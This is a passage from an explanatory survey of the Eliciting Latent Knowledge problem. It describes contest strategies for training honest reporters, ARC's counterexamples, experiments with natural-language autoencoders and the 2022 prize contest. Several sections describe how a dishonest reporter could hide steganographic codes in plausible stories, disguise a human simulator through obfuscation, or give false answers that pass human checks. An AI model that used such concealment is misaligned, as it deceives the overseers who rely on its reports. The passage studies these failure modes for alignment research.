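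In *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts*, a contestant describes an entry in which the reporter has to help the AI system itself. The contestant agrees that information hidden in human-sounding speech is the idea's biggest flaw.

### Removing the code

Builders can reduce how much information the wording carries by rewriting every answer in a standard form, or by asking only questions with a few possible answers. They can also require the answers to be consistent with each other, so the reporter can't make up each one independently. This requirement could make a code much harder to compute.

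Krakovna, Varma and Kumar suggest penalizing long or unpredictable answers, and training another network to detect questions and answers that don't look human. The penalty on unpredictability relies on coded answers varying more than true ones. In the table, coded answers carry 1 bit each and true ones carry 0.47. But a code could use "yes" 90% of the time and vary only which questions get a "no". Ten answers would then carry the same 4.7 bits as honest ones, and the reporter could use those bits to convey whichever activations were hardest to guess. That reporter would probably still be more useful to the auxiliary AI than one that had to use the bits to report on the diamond. In reply to a commenter, one of the three agreed that simple measures like this penalty don't deal with steganography in general.

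A builder might try swapping auxiliary AIs during training, so that a code shared by only one pair of models stops working. But training would then reward all the models for settling on the same code.

### Codes made of plausible stories

A reporter can get past all of these repairs by encoding its message in which story it tells. It picks a state of affairs that a person would consider consistent with the footage, then answers every question as if that story were true. Its answers are plainly worded and fit together.

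Suppose people would find 1,024 different stories equally plausible after watching the footage. Choosing one of them conveys 10 bits. The direct translator has to choose the true story. If only eight of the stories ever happen, all equally often, its choice conveys 3 bits.

The reporter has to find a story that encodes the right message and also looks like a typical sample of what a person would believe, which may be computationally infeasible. The Alignment Research Center therefore imagines worlds in which some details are easy to vary. For example, what is happening on the far side of the moon doesn't affect any other answer, so the reporter could use that detail to encode almost any message. A builder can avoid asking such obviously irrelevant questions.

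But whenever tampering seems possible, many relevant details are also open, such as who did it, when and how. The footage doesn't settle *whether* anyone tampered either, so the reporter may also use its answer to that question, the owners' most important one, as part of the code.

The Center considers it a substantial extra assumption that such an efficient code exists, and it awarded prizes to the proposals that only this counterexample could defeat. This seems fair, because the repairs do make a dishonest reporter's work harder, though nobody has shown that they make it harder than translating.

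### Describing the activations of real models

Researchers have since trained language models on nearly the same task. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used one model to describe an activation vector *h* in a short text *z*, and another to reconstruct the vector as *R*(*z*). They trained both to reduce the average of

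‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also credits this training with preventing descriptions that the second model can exploit but a person can't understand.

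Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions for steganography, or hidden codes, by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, and the effect didn't grow during training. The researchers found little evidence of steganography, although they think it would probably appear under enough optimization.

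These tests can detect a code in the wording, but a false story would survive paraphrasing and translation. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, researchers started the training with deliberately false descriptions instead. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 check the final descriptions against the text that the model had been reading:

| Starting descriptions | Variation in activations reconstructed | Claims true of the text |
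|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 70% | 7.6% |
| Deliberate falsehoods | 68% | 0.7% |

Rewarding reconstruction did almost nothing to make the false descriptions true. It also made the ordinary descriptions less accurate than they were before this stage of training, when 21% of their claims were true. One possible reason is that a few true details are enough for reconstruction. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a system trained only on the final paragraph of each description still reconstructed 67% of the variation. Another possible reason is that the falsehoods follow a pattern that the second model learns to interpret, much as in the breaker's counterexample. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

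Larger models do better. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's general theme and 24% of claims about details were true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so true claims carry more of the useful information on average.

The descriptions can also reveal things that a model doesn't report when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on questions about attributes such as the native language of people who had written essays in English. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself.

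This gives some support to the idea that a useful description will contain latent knowledge. But the researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell which descriptions to believe. The contest proposals would add training on human answers, which should suppress false statements that people can check. For statements they can't check, a reward for being useful to another model appears to be a weak incentive to be honest.

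### Answers that help a person

A person wouldn't know the code, so a builder could instead reward answers that help a *person* predict the rest of the video. But the human simulator's answers help more than the direct translator's, because it has the predicted video and gives the answers a person would give after watching it.

Suppose the vault has stolen the diamond and corrupted the camera's memory in a way no human understands, so the video still shows the diamond. If the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, a person may wrongly expect the video to show an empty pedestal. If the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, the person correctly expects the video to show it. The false answer is more useful for predicting the video because it makes the camera appear to work as the person expects.

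The simulator needs more computation to take the whole future video into account. But a builder who tries to exploit this faces the earlier counterexample of the robber who tampers first.

### Handing work to a model of human inference

An honest translation might also save the predictor some work. If the predictor can express its state in human terms, another AI that is very good at inference in the human model can take over part of the problem. The Alignment Research Center describes a proposal along these lines:

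1. The predictor runs for a while and reaches a state *S*.
2. The reporter translates *S* into a state *S*′ of the human model.
3. A "human-inference-engine" works out what follows from *S*′.
4. The reporter translates the result back, and the predictor combines it with *S* and finishes its forecast.

This would not help a human simulator, because it has to do all of the human inference itself to produce *S*′. A direct translator could use the engine to do useful computation.

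But there may be better ways to use the engine than describing the situation truthfully. Suppose the predictor needs the result of a long calculation *C*. The reporter can describe a room where a computer is running *C* and what happens next depends on its output, so the engine has to carry out *C* to work out what follows. If the engine spends nearly all its time on *C*, this is close to the best possible use of it, even though the real room contains no such computer.

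A person who read *S*′ would probably find the computer suspicious. The builder could penalize implausible states, but this would favor a reporter that finds a more natural-looking situation that makes the engine do the same work.

### Penalizing reporters that resemble models of people

Other contestants tried to recognize the human simulator by what it contains. Since it does inference in the human model, it should have a lot in common with a model that people have trained to predict human behaviour. A builder could look for this in several ways:

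- Train another model to predict a person's behaviour from the reporter's activations, and penalize the reporter if this works well.
- Measure how much the reporter has to change before it becomes a good predictor of people.
- Compare its internal structure with that of a known predictor of people.

An honest reporter also gives the answers people would give to easy questions, so the builder needs to test how well a reporter predicts people separately from how well it answers questions. The test could use people's guesses about cases they are unsure of, which the training data leaves out, or their estimates of their own uncertainty. The direct translator needs neither to answer questions.

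The breaker responds with an obfuscated human simulator. In cryptography, obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it gives the same outputs but is very hard to understand or modify. The Alignment Research Center mentions a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which many people consider possible. With it, nobody could adapt the reporter to another task except by feeding it questions and using the answers. Much simpler obfuscation would be enough to defeat the contest entries.

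Scrambling makes the reporter larger and slower, so the counterexample requires a big enough gap between simulating and translating. For instance, if the simulator takes 10,000 bits and the translator 50,000, scrambling can add up to 40,000 bits before the translator becomes simpler.

The scrambled simulator can do badly on every test of predicting people. Access to it also doesn't help the builder make a model that does well on those tests, because unscrambling it can be harder than training such a model from scratch. The builder therefore can't tell from a low penalty whether the reporter is honest or has only hidden its model of people. The penalty may even make hiding more likely, since it rewards any change that conceals the simulation from the test.

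## Training reporters along a series of stronger predictors

In many of the counterexamples so far, the predictor is already trained, and translating it is much harder than simulating a person. Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and the pair of Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas proposed starting earlier, while the predictor is still easy to translate. In the Alignment Research Center's description, the builder trains a series of gradually more complex predictors, *M*₁ to *M*ₙ, with a reporter for each, *R*₁ to *R*ₙ. Only the predictors have to improve, whereas the earlier extrapolation proposal needed a series of better and better evaluators.

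An ordinary complexity penalty would apply to the last reporter as a whole. Here the builder penalizes *R*₁ for its complexity and every later reporter only for how much it differs from the one before:

penalty for *R*ₖ₊₁ = bits needed to turn *R*ₖ into *R*ₖ₊₁

### Many small updates

The proposal rests on two hopes. One is that direct translation is the simplest or fastest way to answer questions about a sufficiently simple predictor, so that *R*₁ will be honest. The other is that each predictor is so similar to the last that adapting an honest reporter takes a smaller update than replacing it with a human simulator. The update needed for a replacement always has some minimum size, because the reporter has to acquire a model of how people reason. The builder can make the honest update smaller by making successive predictors more similar.

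Suppose that a simulator takes 10,000 bits, that a translator for *M*₁ takes 5,000, and that each new predictor adds 500 bits to the translator:

| Predictor | Whole translator | Honest update | Switch to a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M*₂ | 5,500 bits | 500 bits | 10,000 bits |
| *M*₁₂ | 10,500 bits | 500 bits | 10,000 bits |
| *M*₉₁ | 50,000 bits | 500 bits | 10,000 bits |

From *M*₁₂ onwards, an ordinary complexity penalty would select the simulator. If the builder instead penalizes only the change from the previous reporter, the honest update at every step takes one-twentieth as many bits as switching to the simulator. The steps could also be much larger. A builder who trained a reporter for only every 18th predictor would need five updates of 9,000 bits, each still smaller than the switch.

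However, the method works only if the builder settles on each reporter before training the next. If training minimized the total number of bits over the whole series, it would favor a simulator over the honest reporters. The honest reporters would need 50,000 bits, while a simulator would need 10,000 at the start and very few afterwards, since it only has to find the footage in each new predictor.

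Neighbouring predictors also have to store their knowledge in similar ways. If the builder trained each one from scratch, the information about the diamond could end up in different nodes every time, and the old translator would be useless. The builder would do better to save copies of a single predictor as it trains. This also keeps the method competitive, because separately training a long series of predictors, each with 10% more computation than the last, would take about 11 times as much computation as training the final one alone.

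Switching to a human simulator might also take fewer bits as predictors get stronger. Stronger predictors will probably model people better, and a reporter may be able to reuse that model. If switching then took 400 bits, training would favor it over a 500-bit honest update. The builder could respond with smaller steps, as long as there are intermediate predictors that also make the honest update smaller.

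### Starting with a weak predictor

A weak predictor may be simple, but it may also miss things that the people who label the data can infer. Suppose a man enters the vault, blocks the camera's view of the pedestal with his back, and leaves with a bulge in his coat. People infer that he has the diamond, while *M*₁ has learned only how coats and backs move. The direct translator can't report an inference that *M*₁ never made, so it answers wrongly when asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, while a human simulator makes the inference itself and answers correctly. The builder therefore needs a first predictor that already infers whatever the labels depend on, or questions easy enough for the predictor they have.

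The first copies of a network may also be harder to translate than some later ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues needed more complicated maps between algorithms and activations early in training than later. A network that has learned almost nothing has no tidy concept for a map to find. Translation could become easier for a while, as the network picks up concepts like ours, and then harder as it goes beyond them. If so, the series should begin somewhere in the middle, and the builder would have to find where.

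### A second way of predicting

In its counterexample, the Alignment Research Center grants that *R*₁ is honest. It considers predictors that acquire a fundamentally different way of predicting the world, which it calls a new "mode".

The Game of Life has two such modes. A predictor could keep track of objects such as gliders, or of individual cells. A glider moves one square diagonally every four steps, so a predictor that tracks objects can forecast its position 400 steps ahead by adding 100 to each coordinate. A predictor that tracks cells applies the rules to every cell on the grid 400 times. There is no obvious method halfway between the two.

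The predictor can still change gradually, because it can run both modes and average their forecasts. If *w* is the weight of the cell mode, then

*p*(*o*) = (1 − *w*) × *p*_objects(*o*) + *w* × *p*_cells(*o*)

As *w* rises slowly from zero to one, each predictor in the series makes almost the same forecasts as the one before. But a direct translator has to translate both modes as soon as *w* is above zero. In the earlier illustration with five objects of 10,000 cells each, even if *w* only rises from 0 to 0.001, updating the direct translator takes 50,000 bits for the list of cell patterns, while adding a human simulator for the new mode takes 12,000. Smaller steps don't help, because no step contains just part of the new mode.

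At first the new mode has little influence on the forecasts, so the reporter can ignore it. Suppose the penalty for the resulting wrong answers is 100,000 × *w*, in the same units as the bits. Adding a simulator is then worthwhile once *w* passes 12%, whereas adding a translator would be worthwhile only above 50%. Training therefore adds the simulator first, and once the simulator answers the labelled questions correctly, a translator would not improve those answers.

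The result is a mixed reporter, which translates the old mode honestly and simulates a person for the new one. Suppose both modes of the vault's predictor infer a theft, but the footage would convince any viewer that the diamond is safe. If the reporter averages its two answers as the predictor averages its forecasts, it gives a probability of *w* that the diamond is safe. It answers 12% when the simulator first appears, 50% when the modes have equal weight, and 95% when the cell mode has nearly taken over. The predictor is certain of the theft throughout. Apart from the first jump, the answers change so slowly that comparing each reporter with the previous one would reveal little.

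A mixed reporter might also switch between translating and simulating, depending on how the predictor represents each piece of knowledge. It could then report every theft that the predictor represents in terms of objects but miss all those represented in terms of cells. Its success with the object-based thefts would give the owners false confidence that it would report the others.

Shiller describes a related failure in *Two challenges for ELK*. If an AI's opinions depend on several specialized sub-agents, each with its own beliefs, a reporter might learn to read only one of them because it was usually right in training. Shiller compares this to finding out what the US Senate thinks by asking Joe Manchin, a senator whose vote was often decisive at the time. That method might stop working after the next election. In a series of predictors, the reporter that ignores the new mode would have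 the same problem. It would still translate faithfully, but from a part of the predictor that no longer determined the forecasts.

Before ARC, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on this kind of translation and discussed "ontological crises", in which an agent learns a new model of the world and must work out what its old goals mean in the new terms. Christiano and colleagues studied a single trained predictor instead, though they thought the difference was mostly one of framing. The proposal to train a series of reporters makes the learning process matter again. The proposal handles gradual change well, but a new mode is an ontological crisis for the reporter even if the predictor adopts it gradually.

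### Bridging the gap

A builder might reply that averaging two modes is a wasteful way to predict. A better predictor could simulate most of the grid with gliders and only the important regions with cells. It would then need an internal translator to turn gliders into cells at the edges of those regions.

The reporter could use that translator as a dictionary. To tell whether a certain object is at a certain place, it could have the predictor convert the object into cells and then check whether those cells are there. It wouldn't need to store the 50,000 bits of cell patterns, because the predictor would already contain them. If the predictor built up the dictionary one object at a time, the honest update would again be a series of small steps.

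The Alignment Research Center answers that its counterexamples already concern cases where translation is more complex than either mode. It thinks the breaker can easily also assume that an internal translator improves the forecasts less than using the same number of bits for the new mode. For example, if the object mode takes 8,000 bits and the cell mode 2,000, a 50,000-bit dictionary would be five times as large as both modes together. The predictor's forecasts might improve more if it used those bits to store which patterns of cells are common in its world. The cell mode would keep improving until the object mode was unnecessary, and the predictor would never have built a translator between them.

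This answer counts only bits, but a predictor may also be short of computation. On a grid of a million cells, forecasting 400 steps with the cell mode takes 400 million cell updates, while moving a glider takes two additions. A predictor with only enough computation to run the cell mode in a few places would have a good reason to learn the dictionary, even a large one. The builder's reply is therefore strongest when running the new mode everywhere takes too much computation. The counterexample still stands, because the breaker can choose a predictor with computation to spare under ARC's rules. But it depends on that assumption, and nobody has shown how often real networks would satisfy it.

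### Whether early honesty lasts

According to the Alignment Research Center, the proposal is closely related to a common optimistic view among machine learning researchers that a system made honest early in training will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates while becoming dishonest would take a larger one. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano describes a broader version of this optimism. His impression is that many optimists expect to find some strategy that leads sufficiently smart models to report their beliefs honestly instead of learning to game the loss function. Because so many people rely on this, he wants to look for cases where it seems hard. He also disagrees with researchers who dismiss the whole project, since he would want to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem is hard. A predictor with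 two modes is a good candidate for a hard case for the claim that early honesty lasts.

The claim depends on how much a network's history affects the final result. Hubinger calls this "path dependence" in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, and considers both high and low path dependence plausible. Different training runs can produce very different models if path dependence is high, but produce similar ones if it is low. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* gives a simple example of each. With low path dependence, making a network learn feature A before feature B doesn't change the final model. With high path dependence, A might lead to feature C and B to feature D, where C and D are mutually exclusive, so an early intervention can determine which of the two the network ends up with.

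If path dependence is low, starting with an honest reporter gives no protection, because training will end with the human simulator whenever the simulator is the better solution overall. If it is high, the reporter may stay honest, but perhaps only because training stops before it changes. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* notes that training might move from one apparent end state to the other in a way that resembles grokking, where a network fairly suddenly learns a general method long after memorizing its training data.

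The series of reporters depends less on luck than ordinary training does, because it deliberately creates path dependence by penalizing each change. Ordinary training has no such penalty, and methods that keep a network simple usually favour small parameters rather than parameters close to those of an earlier, honest version. The optimistic view therefore needs more favourable assumptions than the contest proposal, and the counterexample of the two modes applies to both.

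Recent experiments suggest that a model's starting point affects how truthful it is after training, but that training can still make it less truthful. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, descriptions that started from Claude's best guesses ended up more truthful than those that started from deliberate falsehoods, though both were about equally useful for reconstructing activations. This is consistent with high path dependence. But training made the better descriptions much less accurate than they were at the start.

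Harris and colleagues found a similar pattern in the models they trained without descriptions of the evaluator. The political model became less even-handed, while the arithmetic model kept approving wrong sums about as often as before. Bad habits can therefore persist through training, just as honesty can. In ELK, error-free labels wouldn't push an honest reporter towards simulation, but a penalty on complexity or computation could.

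In none of these experiments did the model switch to a new way of solving its task partway through, which is when the counterexample predicts that reporters will stop being honest. Researchers could test this using grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and later learns a solution that generalizes. They could save copies of the network before, during and after the change, train a reporter on each copy with a penalty for differing from the previous reporter, and check whether the reporters stay honest about facts that the labels never covered.

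## The 2022 prize contest and its results

Many of the strategies described so far came from a contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran in January and February 2022. When ARC announced the contest, it thought it had explored only a small fraction of the possible training strategies and that many people could help with the rest. It also wanted to help more people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. At the time, ARC consisted of two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu. Holden Karnofsky (2022), who was on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire.

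### The rules

To win a prize, an entrant had to specify a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had already described. A strategy could win without solving ELK, as long as the breaker would need to assume something new about the test case to defeat it.

The Alignment Research Center summarized the existing counterexamples as nine features of a single imaginary world. For instance, the predictor is enormous but has a short description, translating its concepts can be arbitrarily complicated, and some tampering leaves no trace that people could ever find. A strategy had to work with all nine features at once, so an entrant couldn't assume a complicated predictor to get around one counterexample and a small, simple one to get around another. Entrants could instead argue that some of the features were impossible or contradicted each other.

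ARC advised anyone proposing a regularizer to find at least one concrete case with all nine features in which the penalty favoured the direct translator. It held strategies based only on a model's behaviour to a higher standard. Entrants could submit a vague idea if they also supplied a new counterexample that defeated the whole category. Otherwise, the idea had to be precise enough for ARC to see how to implement it.

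Any strategy that met ARC's minimum standard would earn $5,000. ARC reserved the top prize of $50,000 for a proposal that it hadn't considered before and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. It offered amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew, new counterexamples, and entries that otherwise clarified the problem. People could enter several times but wouldn't get a separate prize for each entry. According to Astral Codex Ten, ARC also offered winners a free trip to California to meet each other, and a chance of a job.

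The deadline was February 15. Before then, ARC could respond to a popular idea by publishing it with a counterexample, which later entries would also have to handle.

By the time ARC announced the contest, it had already given $11,000 in retroactive prizes to four people for earlier proposals. It had also added counterexamples to those proposals to its list, which set a higher standard for new ones. David Dalrymple received $5,000, Ramana Kumar $3,000, John Maxwell $2,000 and Yonadav Shavit $1,000.

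In a comment on the Alignment Research Center announcement of the first-round winners, Dalrymple described asking ARC to give a quarter of this prize to Scott Viteri. Dalrymple estimated that the idea would have been about half as likely without an earlier comment by Viteri, and divided the credit by Shapley value. This rule from game theory averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined in. If Dalrymple alone is worth half an idea and Viteri alone is worth nothing, the shares are

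- Dalrymple: (½ + 1) / 2 = ¾
- Viteri: (0 + ½) / 2 = ¼

which gives Viteri $1,250.

### The winners

ARC evaluated the early entries first. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers 30 distinct proposals that 25 people had submitted before January 14, and lists $70,000 in awards:

- $20,000 to Sam Marks
- $10,000 each to Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Scott Viteri, Jacob Hilton and the anonymous contestant "P"
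- $5,000 to Maria Shakhova
- $5,000 to Jacob Hilton and Holly Mandel for a joint proposal

ARC counts eight winners, but it counts Hilton twice, so there were seven. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned another $15,000, but he was ineligible because he was on the board.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and the largest was less than half of the top prize offered.

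ARC grouped the prizewinning strategies into families and gave a counterexample to each:

| Family | Prizewinners named | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI | Hoagy Cunningham; Gary Dunkerley; Gabor Fuisz; Curtis Huebner; Holden Karnofsky; Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar; Dmitrii Krasheninnikov; James Lucassen; John Maxwell; Edmund Mills; James Payor; Mary Phuong; Andreas Robinson; Stefan Schouten; Carl Shulman; Simon Skade | A code hidden in the choice between plausible stories |
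| Require continuous answers | Sam Marks | A predictor in which a tiny edit can reverse a fact |
| Limit which activations the reporter reads | Bryan Chen; Jacob Hilton; Holden Karnofsky; Thane Ruthenis; Maria Shakhova; Kevin Wang | Human beliefs that take fewer activations to predict than the truth |
| Compress the predictor's state | Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer; "P" | A compressor that simulates a person |
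| Use the reporter to change the predictor | Abram Demski | A planted signal that fakes the change |
| Train a series of reporters | Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas; Oam Patel; Derek Shiller | A predictor that adds a second way of predicting |
| Let the predictor hand work to a model of human inference | None | An invented situation that makes the model do other calculations |

Of the 29 named entries, 16 belong to the first family. The table doesn't include every winner, because ARC's families cover only about 90% of the submissions. Viteri and Mandel both won money in the first round but don't appear under any family.

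### What a prize meant

ARC gave prizes to entries that it thought handled all the counterexamples on its list. A prize didn't mean that ARC expected the strategy to work, since the post announcing the winners also explained how each family of strategies could fail. Some winners also published ways to defeat their own entries, as Krakovna, Varma and Kumar did in *ELK contest submission*.

The lack of a prize is even harder to interpret. The Alignment Research Center wrote that not winning wasn't a consistent sign of a proposal's value, because many entries contained interesting ideas but didn't meet the condition. It also said it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made plenty of mistakes, which it didn't have time to correct.

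One difficulty was deciding when a counterexample counted as new. For example, some entries penalized a reporter for the number of activations it reads. The counterexample to this penalty has the same structure as the one in which the robber tampers first, but is technically different. ARC was unsure whether entries with such a penalty deserved prizes, but it mostly avoided the question because most of them had other components that required a more complicated counterexample.

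We can't tell from the published figures how much the standards changed. If we count the first-round awards as seven of the 32 prizes, about 23% of the early proposals won prizes, compared with 15% of the later ones. ARC might have become stricter, but the later entries might also have been weaker, or closer to ideas it had already addressed.

### Most ideas were already familiar

The number and quality of submissions surprised the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But at a high level, most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it concluded that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

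This could mean that ARC had explored more of the possible strategies than it thought, but the entrants weren't working independently. They all started from the same report, which framed the problem in terms of a predictor, a reporter and a human simulator, and many extended strategies from it. Some were already close to the project. Barnes had worked with Christiano at OpenAI, and the 2021 report thanks Shulman and Karnofsky for discussions and comments. So the contest is good evidence that people who accept ARC's framing tend to have similar ideas, but weaker evidence that no very different strategy exists.

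The time people spent also makes the convergence less surprising. In the comments on *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a member of ARC's staff expected many existing alignment researchers to need less than an hour to produce a proposal. One experienced researcher spent about five hours becoming very familiar with the report and then one hour producing a proposal and a counterexample to it. ARC had been working on the problem for months, so it had probably thought of most ideas that someone could find this quickly.

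Astral Codex Ten quotes Xu's assessment from April 2022, two months after the deadline. Xu wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" but hadn't revealed any fundamental obstacle. Xu still thought a complete worst-case solution was plausible, with perhaps a one-in-three chance.

### What participants got out of it

Karnofsky recommended the contest even to people who would never work at ARC. He thought a lack of theoretical research like ARC's was holding up other work on AI risk, because donors and policymakers couldn't tell how hard alignment would be or what would help. Newcomers to most of this research face a huge open problem, but the contest only asked them to make one move in a game of proposals and counterexamples. They had several examples to learn from and were invited to ask naive questions.

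Karnofsky warned that the contest would be difficult and possibly frustrating, and that most people would spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. He had almost no formal technical education, though he had often discussed AI safety with Christiano. He spent 20 to 30 hours on his entries. He wasn't excited about them as progress on alignment, but felt he had achieved his goal of understanding the report well enough to nitpick it.

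Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, estimated how much someone like her could expect to earn by entering. She thought she would have needed about 10 hours to read the report and find an initial idea, then another 10 to develop it, with a 50% chance of winning $5,000. That averages 40 hours per prize, or $125 an hour, and the chance of a larger prize would raise the hourly figure.

A manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, who had never done technical safety research, took a week off work to try the contest. The manager's solution handled the counterexamples to the report's regularizers but failed on a very similar one. The first three days seemed worthwhile to the manager, but the last one or two seemed less so. The manager didn't think the solution had brought humanity noticeably closer to solving alignment, but was more optimistic afterward that people could solve it. Another commenter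 found the vocabulary of the counterexamples overwhelming and suggested that ARC hold a live class.

In a comment on the Alignment Research Center (ARC) post about the first round, one participant reported spending a lot of time on what seemed to be blind alleys while learning some of the basics of modern machine learning. The contest could offer most entrants roughly the same experience, and ARC had designed it partly so that people could learn a lot from strategies that failed.

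### Later reviews

Reviews of the Alignment Research Center post introducing the report are mostly positive about its influence. One reviewer, who entered the contest soon after moving to Berkeley, remembers weekend retreats about ELK and people trading strategies over meals. This reviewer guesses that at least 100 people engaged with the problem, and quite plausibly more than 500. One of the reviewer's friends came to Berkeley to work on it, stayed in the field, and became a research resident at Anthropic. Another reviewer considers the report one of the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community, and thinks the shared focus gave people a better idea of how quickly such research progresses.

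These are impressions from people inside the community, and nobody knows how many of the entrants would have started working on AI safety anyway. The first reviewer also has some sympathy for the argument that ELK reduced independent thinking, a likely downside of having so many newcomers work on the same problem using the same terms.

Reviewers also complained that the report was long and dense. One gave up after a few pages, despite admiring the work. Another thought ELK made a poor introduction by itself, and that people would understand it better after reading *My research methodology*, where Christiano explains the reasoning that led to it.

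The contest entrant found that many people didn't know how ELK fit into a larger plan. These people asked whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, where the predictor would come from, and whether a reporter capable enough to interpret a superintelligent predictor would be dangerous too.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a related objection, which Astral Codex Ten quotes. He expects AI systems to become much more capable quite suddenly, perhaps through something other than gradient descent. The reporter might then be unable to read the AI's concepts just when people need the reporter most. If the reporter also becomes much more capable, its developers have to explain why it would stay honest. A winning entry wouldn't necessarily answer this objection, because the Alignment Research Center had advised entrants not to worry about predictors that learn something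 more complicated than straightforward inference.

The same contest entrant also found it strange to reject a proposal because of a single counterexample, when researchers could rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of a bad outcome. For example, ARC might estimate that a strategy makes the direct translator 2% more likely. The entrant asked what ARC would do if it still had no worst-case solution and very powerful AI were two years away.

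The contest ranked proposals to some extent, since ARC gave a prize only if defeating the proposal required a substantial new assumption. But ARC didn't estimate how likely each assumption was to be true. A strategy that fails only in a very strange world and one that fails in most realistic worlds could both win $5,000, as long as defeating each required one new assumption. That difference would matter a lot to someone choosing a method for a real system.

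## Asking why a reporter's answers are consistent

While contestants were extending these strategies, ARC was most excited about an idea from Christiano and colleagues that was too vague to be a contest entry. They had suggested judging a reporter by *why* its answers are consistent, as well as whether they are.

People expect that a dropped object will usually fall and that a diamond in the room at minute 10 is probably still there at minute 11. A direct translator's answers will mostly fit these expectations, but so will those of a good enough human simulator, so penalizing inconsistency may fail to separate the two. A predictor that forecasts the footage correctly should have some internal structure that corresponds to the diamond staying put. The translator's answers are consistent because they expose this structure, while the simulator's are consistent largely because it searches for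 a story that explains the footage.

This standard might be hard to cheat. A reporter that fakes the right correlations between tampering and a safe diamond will look consistent, but often only because it has inferred what the checks test for. Even if it cheated more skilfully, its consistency would still come from its reasoning about its training rather than from the predictor.

### Three uses for a reason

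Christiano and colleagues think of a reason roughly as a way to verify that a predictor and reporter are probably consistent. The crudest way is to run them on many inputs and check, but there is often a shorter one. If one neuron represents the diamond being in the room at minute 10, another represents it being there at minute 11, and a large weight connects them, then that weight explains most of the consistency. They weren't sure this definition was right. A reason might instead be a chain of small relationships that add up to a large one, or a pattern in which facts are independent of which others.

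Training could then search for a reporter and a reason together, and use the reason in one of three ways:

1. Prefer simple reasons. The translator's consistency should follow directly from local facts about the predictor. Explaining the simulator's takes a detour, from the predictor to patterns in the footage, and from those patterns to the answers.
2. Prefer reasons that depend on the predictor more than on the reporter. This is closest to the original intuition, but nobody knew how to define it.
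3. Treat the reason as evidence for a hypothesis *H*, that the predictor and the human are reasoning about the same reality and the reporter matches up the right parts of their models.

For the last of these, the builder would accept *H* if

P(reason | *H*) / P(reason | random reporter) > 1 / P(*H*)

Suppose *H* has a prior probability of one in a million, and a certain reason would almost surely turn up if *H* were true, but for only one random reporter in a billion. Finding that reason multiplies the odds of *H* by about a billion, to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. The human simulator's consistency is much weaker evidence, because its search will find a coherent story whether or not it has matched anything correctly.

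Besides his 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution, Christiano gave a 25% chance in 2021 of major progress within a year that would change the whole picture. A year later, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC was working almost entirely on reasons. It had a more definite plan, but no adequate definition of an explanation and no new way to train an honest reporter. This hardly counts as major progress, but that outcome is consistent with a 25% forecast.

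### Explanations weaker than proofs

Nobody expects to prove that a large network will forecast a stable diamond, so ARC needed a kind of explanation less strict than a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from how mathematicians estimate things they can't prove. For example, about one number in 13.8 near one million is prime. If we know nothing about how *x* being prime is related to *x* + 2 being prime, the natural guess for how often both are prime comes from multiplying the probabilities, which gives about one in 190.

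This guess can be revised. If *x* is an odd prime, then *x* + 2 is also odd, so it is twice as likely to be prime as a random number. This and other known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%, to one in 145. The guess fails completely for *x* and *x* + 1, because one of them is always even.

A heuristic estimator is a program that would do this kind of reasoning automatically. It takes a quantity *X* and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess Ẽ(*X*, π₁, …, πₙ). Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it receives a proof, the estimator always returns a number and revises it as arguments are added.

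Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and an irrelevant argument shouldn't change its estimates. These properties are easy to violate. Suppose the estimator always guesses the midpoint between the highest and lowest values anyone has proved possible. If nobody can prove anything about two yes-or-no facts, it gives each of their four combinations a probability of ½, for a total of 2 instead of 1. In 2022 the researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties.

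A heuristic explanation of a network's behaviour is a set of arguments that lets an estimator predict the behaviour from the network's weights. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because only a program has to read it.

### The normal reason for seeing a diamond

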